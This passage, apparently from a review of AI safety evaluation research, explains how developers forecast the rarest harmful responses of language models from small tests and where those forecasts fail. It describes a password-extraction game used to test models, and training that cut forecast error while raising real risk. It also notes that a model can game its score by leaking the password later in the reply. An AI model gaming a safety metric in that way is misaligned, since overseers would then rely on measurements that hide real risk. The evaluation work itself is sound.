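Part of the error comes from chance in the ranking. The fit assumes that one query in 1,001 exceeds the highest of 1,000 scores, but the true fraction varies from test to test and is about one in 1,800 when averaged on a logarithmic scale. The fit therefore tends to underestimate how rare the highest score is, which makes scores seem to rise faster with rarity than they do. The resulting forecasts are too high on average, and the excess grows as the fit is extrapolated further.

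Schwarzer and Niekum computed the size of this bias by simulation. In the invented example, if the true one-in-100,000 risk were 31%, the average forecast score would correspond to a risk of 54%. The bias exists even if the true tail is perfectly straight. It is consistent with the results of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, whereas a perfect estimate of Q(n) would have been too low 63% of the time. A different rule for assigning survival values to the ten scores can remove the average bias, but the random variation remains.

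Curvature also causes error. If scores rise more and more slowly as queries get rarer, a straight line overestimates the scores of the rarest queries, and if scores rise faster and faster, it underestimates them. Fitting the line to more than ten scores reduces the effect of luck but includes less extreme queries, where the curve may have a different shape.

The greatest danger arises when the test contains no queries of some rare, harmful kind. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a technique that nearly always elicits a harmful answer. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of containing no such query, while 100,000 future queries will contain about ten. If the test misses them, the fitted line describes only the other queries, and its forecast can be far too low. A better forecaster can't solve this if the common queries contain no information about the rare ones. Importance sampling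 has the same weakness when the proposal model never produces one type of harmful answer.

Forecasts on real prompts have been too high in some cases and too low in others. Schwarzer and Niekum took toxic user prompts from WildChat and scored each by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts of the highest risk were too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, an extrapolation of only about eightfold, from 250 prompts to 2,050, gave a forecast that was too low by a factor of about 60.

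When they forecast other properties of replies from one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, the results differed. Forecasts for the longest and most toxic replies were too high on average, probably because these scores level off near an upper limit. Forecasts for the most improbable reply were too low. A developer therefore can't assume that the method will overestimate risk just because it did so for Jones and colleagues. Their queries about each substance all came from one model given one set of instructions, while WildChat's come from many people with different aims and are more likely to include rare kinds of query.

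### Training a model to fail predictably

The pattern of the highest risks depends on the model, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecaster. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small part that represents the test and a large part that represents deployment. They use the small part to forecast the highest risks in the large part, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

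Without a safeguard, training a model to reduce forecast error can make it more dangerous. When a forecast is too low, raising the risk of the test queries also reduces the error. In one run without the safeguard, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest risk on new queries rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore ignores any correction that would raise a query's risk. It also penalizes changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

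The main language test was a password game in which the system prompt contained a secret password and the queries were attempts to extract it. The risk was the probability that the model's next token would be the password. A small share of the queries (0.32%) were much stronger attacks, so a test set of 44 queries usually contained none of them, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training Qwen3-0.6B this way reduced the squared forecast error for new passwords by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to leak less reduced the error by a factor of less than six, as did correcting the original model's forecasts afterwards.

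The errors are squared, so a 60-fold reduction means the typical error became about eight times smaller, falling from nearly two orders of magnitude to about a quarter of one. But training also lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, which made the risk too small to need an accurate forecast. Training the model only to leak less lowered the risk by about as much.

In a second setting, a simulated agent had to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding traps. The new method reduced the squared error 14-fold, and ordinary training for better performance reduced it 15-fold. After both forecasts received a further correction, the reductions were 52-fold for the new method and 26-fold for ordinary training.

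A version that keeps the model as close as possible to the original is a better test of the idea, because the risks being forecast stay near their original size. This version reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts, where forecasts improved for 33 of 40 new sets. The typical error therefore fell by factors of about 2.1 and 1.8, which are useful but modest improvements.

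Training the method also requires risk scores for sets of queries as large as the deployment being simulated, so a developer who needs only one forecast could measure the worst query in those sets directly. Schwarzer and Niekum expect the method to be most useful when a developer needs many forecasts from small tests. They tried it on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and only on new queries of the same kinds as in training. The forecasts could still miss failures caused by a kind of attack that appears in neither the training data nor the test.

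A model can also learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each of the original and trained 4-billion-parameter models. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, and the trained one in none.

### Forecasting without extrapolation

Angell and colleagues forecast the worst unseen queries without fitting a line. Let F(t) be the share of test queries with a query risk of at most t. If future queries are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance that at least one of n has a risk above t is

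1 − F(t)^n.

They applied this to their 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests, using their importance-sampling estimates of each query's risk. They used a random 30% as the test queries and the other 70% as the unseen queries, and the forecasts closely matched the outcomes at a range of thresholds. Unlike most of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, these used the estimated probability of any harmful answer rather than the probability of one particular sentence.

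Because the formula doesn't use a fitted line, it can't extrapolate beyond the risks in the test. For any threshold above the highest of these, F(t) is 1 and the forecast chance is zero. But when the test is a random 30% of queries, there is a 70% chance that the most dangerous query is among the rest. The method therefore suits moderate thresholds that several test queries have exceeded.

The test was also easier than a real deployment. Each request had 25 rewordings, which the random split divided between the two sides, so the unseen queries were mostly new versions of requests that the test had already covered. Holding out whole requests would have shown how well the forecasts carry over to new subjects. Angell and colleagues suggest using their risk estimates in the straight-line method, which would combine a better measure of harm with extrapolation. The combined method would need to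 account for errors in the estimates, because the ten highest of many noisy estimates tend to be too high.

### Forecasts compared with confidence bounds

Unlike a confidence bound, an extreme-value forecast has no guaranteed error rate. Its accuracy depends on the shape of the tail beyond the data, which the test can't confirm. An error bar on the fitted line would account for chance variation in the ten highest scores, but not for a bend in the line beyond them or for kinds of query missing from the test. Past accuracy is some evidence, but it comes from particular models and query generators, and the WildChat results show that little of it may carry over to others.

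A confidence bound, however, may be too weak to help with the worst query. The highest risk in the invented test of 1,000 queries was 1%, so the rule of three gives 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of all queries have a higher risk. That still allows about 300 more dangerous queries among 100,000 future ones, with risks as high as 100%. The chance that the test already contains the worst of all 101,000 queries is only about 1%. To be 95% sure that none of the 100,000 future queries will be worse than the worst test query, the tester would need about 1.9 million test queries. The forecast of 31% might be wrong, but it is more informative than the bound.

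A forecast can help a developer decide what to do next, such as which type of harm to test further or how closely to monitor a release. A high forecast justifies more testing, and if it turns out to be wrong, the main downside is the unnecessary tests. A low forecast is poor grounds for releasing a model that could cause a catastrophe, because the forecast would also be low if the test lacked the most dangerous kind of query.

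Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast after release, using the highest query risk seen so far as a warning signal. A developer who expands access gradually could forecast the worst query at each stage, then check that forecast against the actual result before expanding further. Each forecast would then require less extrapolation, and the developer would learn how large the errors are for that model and its actual users.
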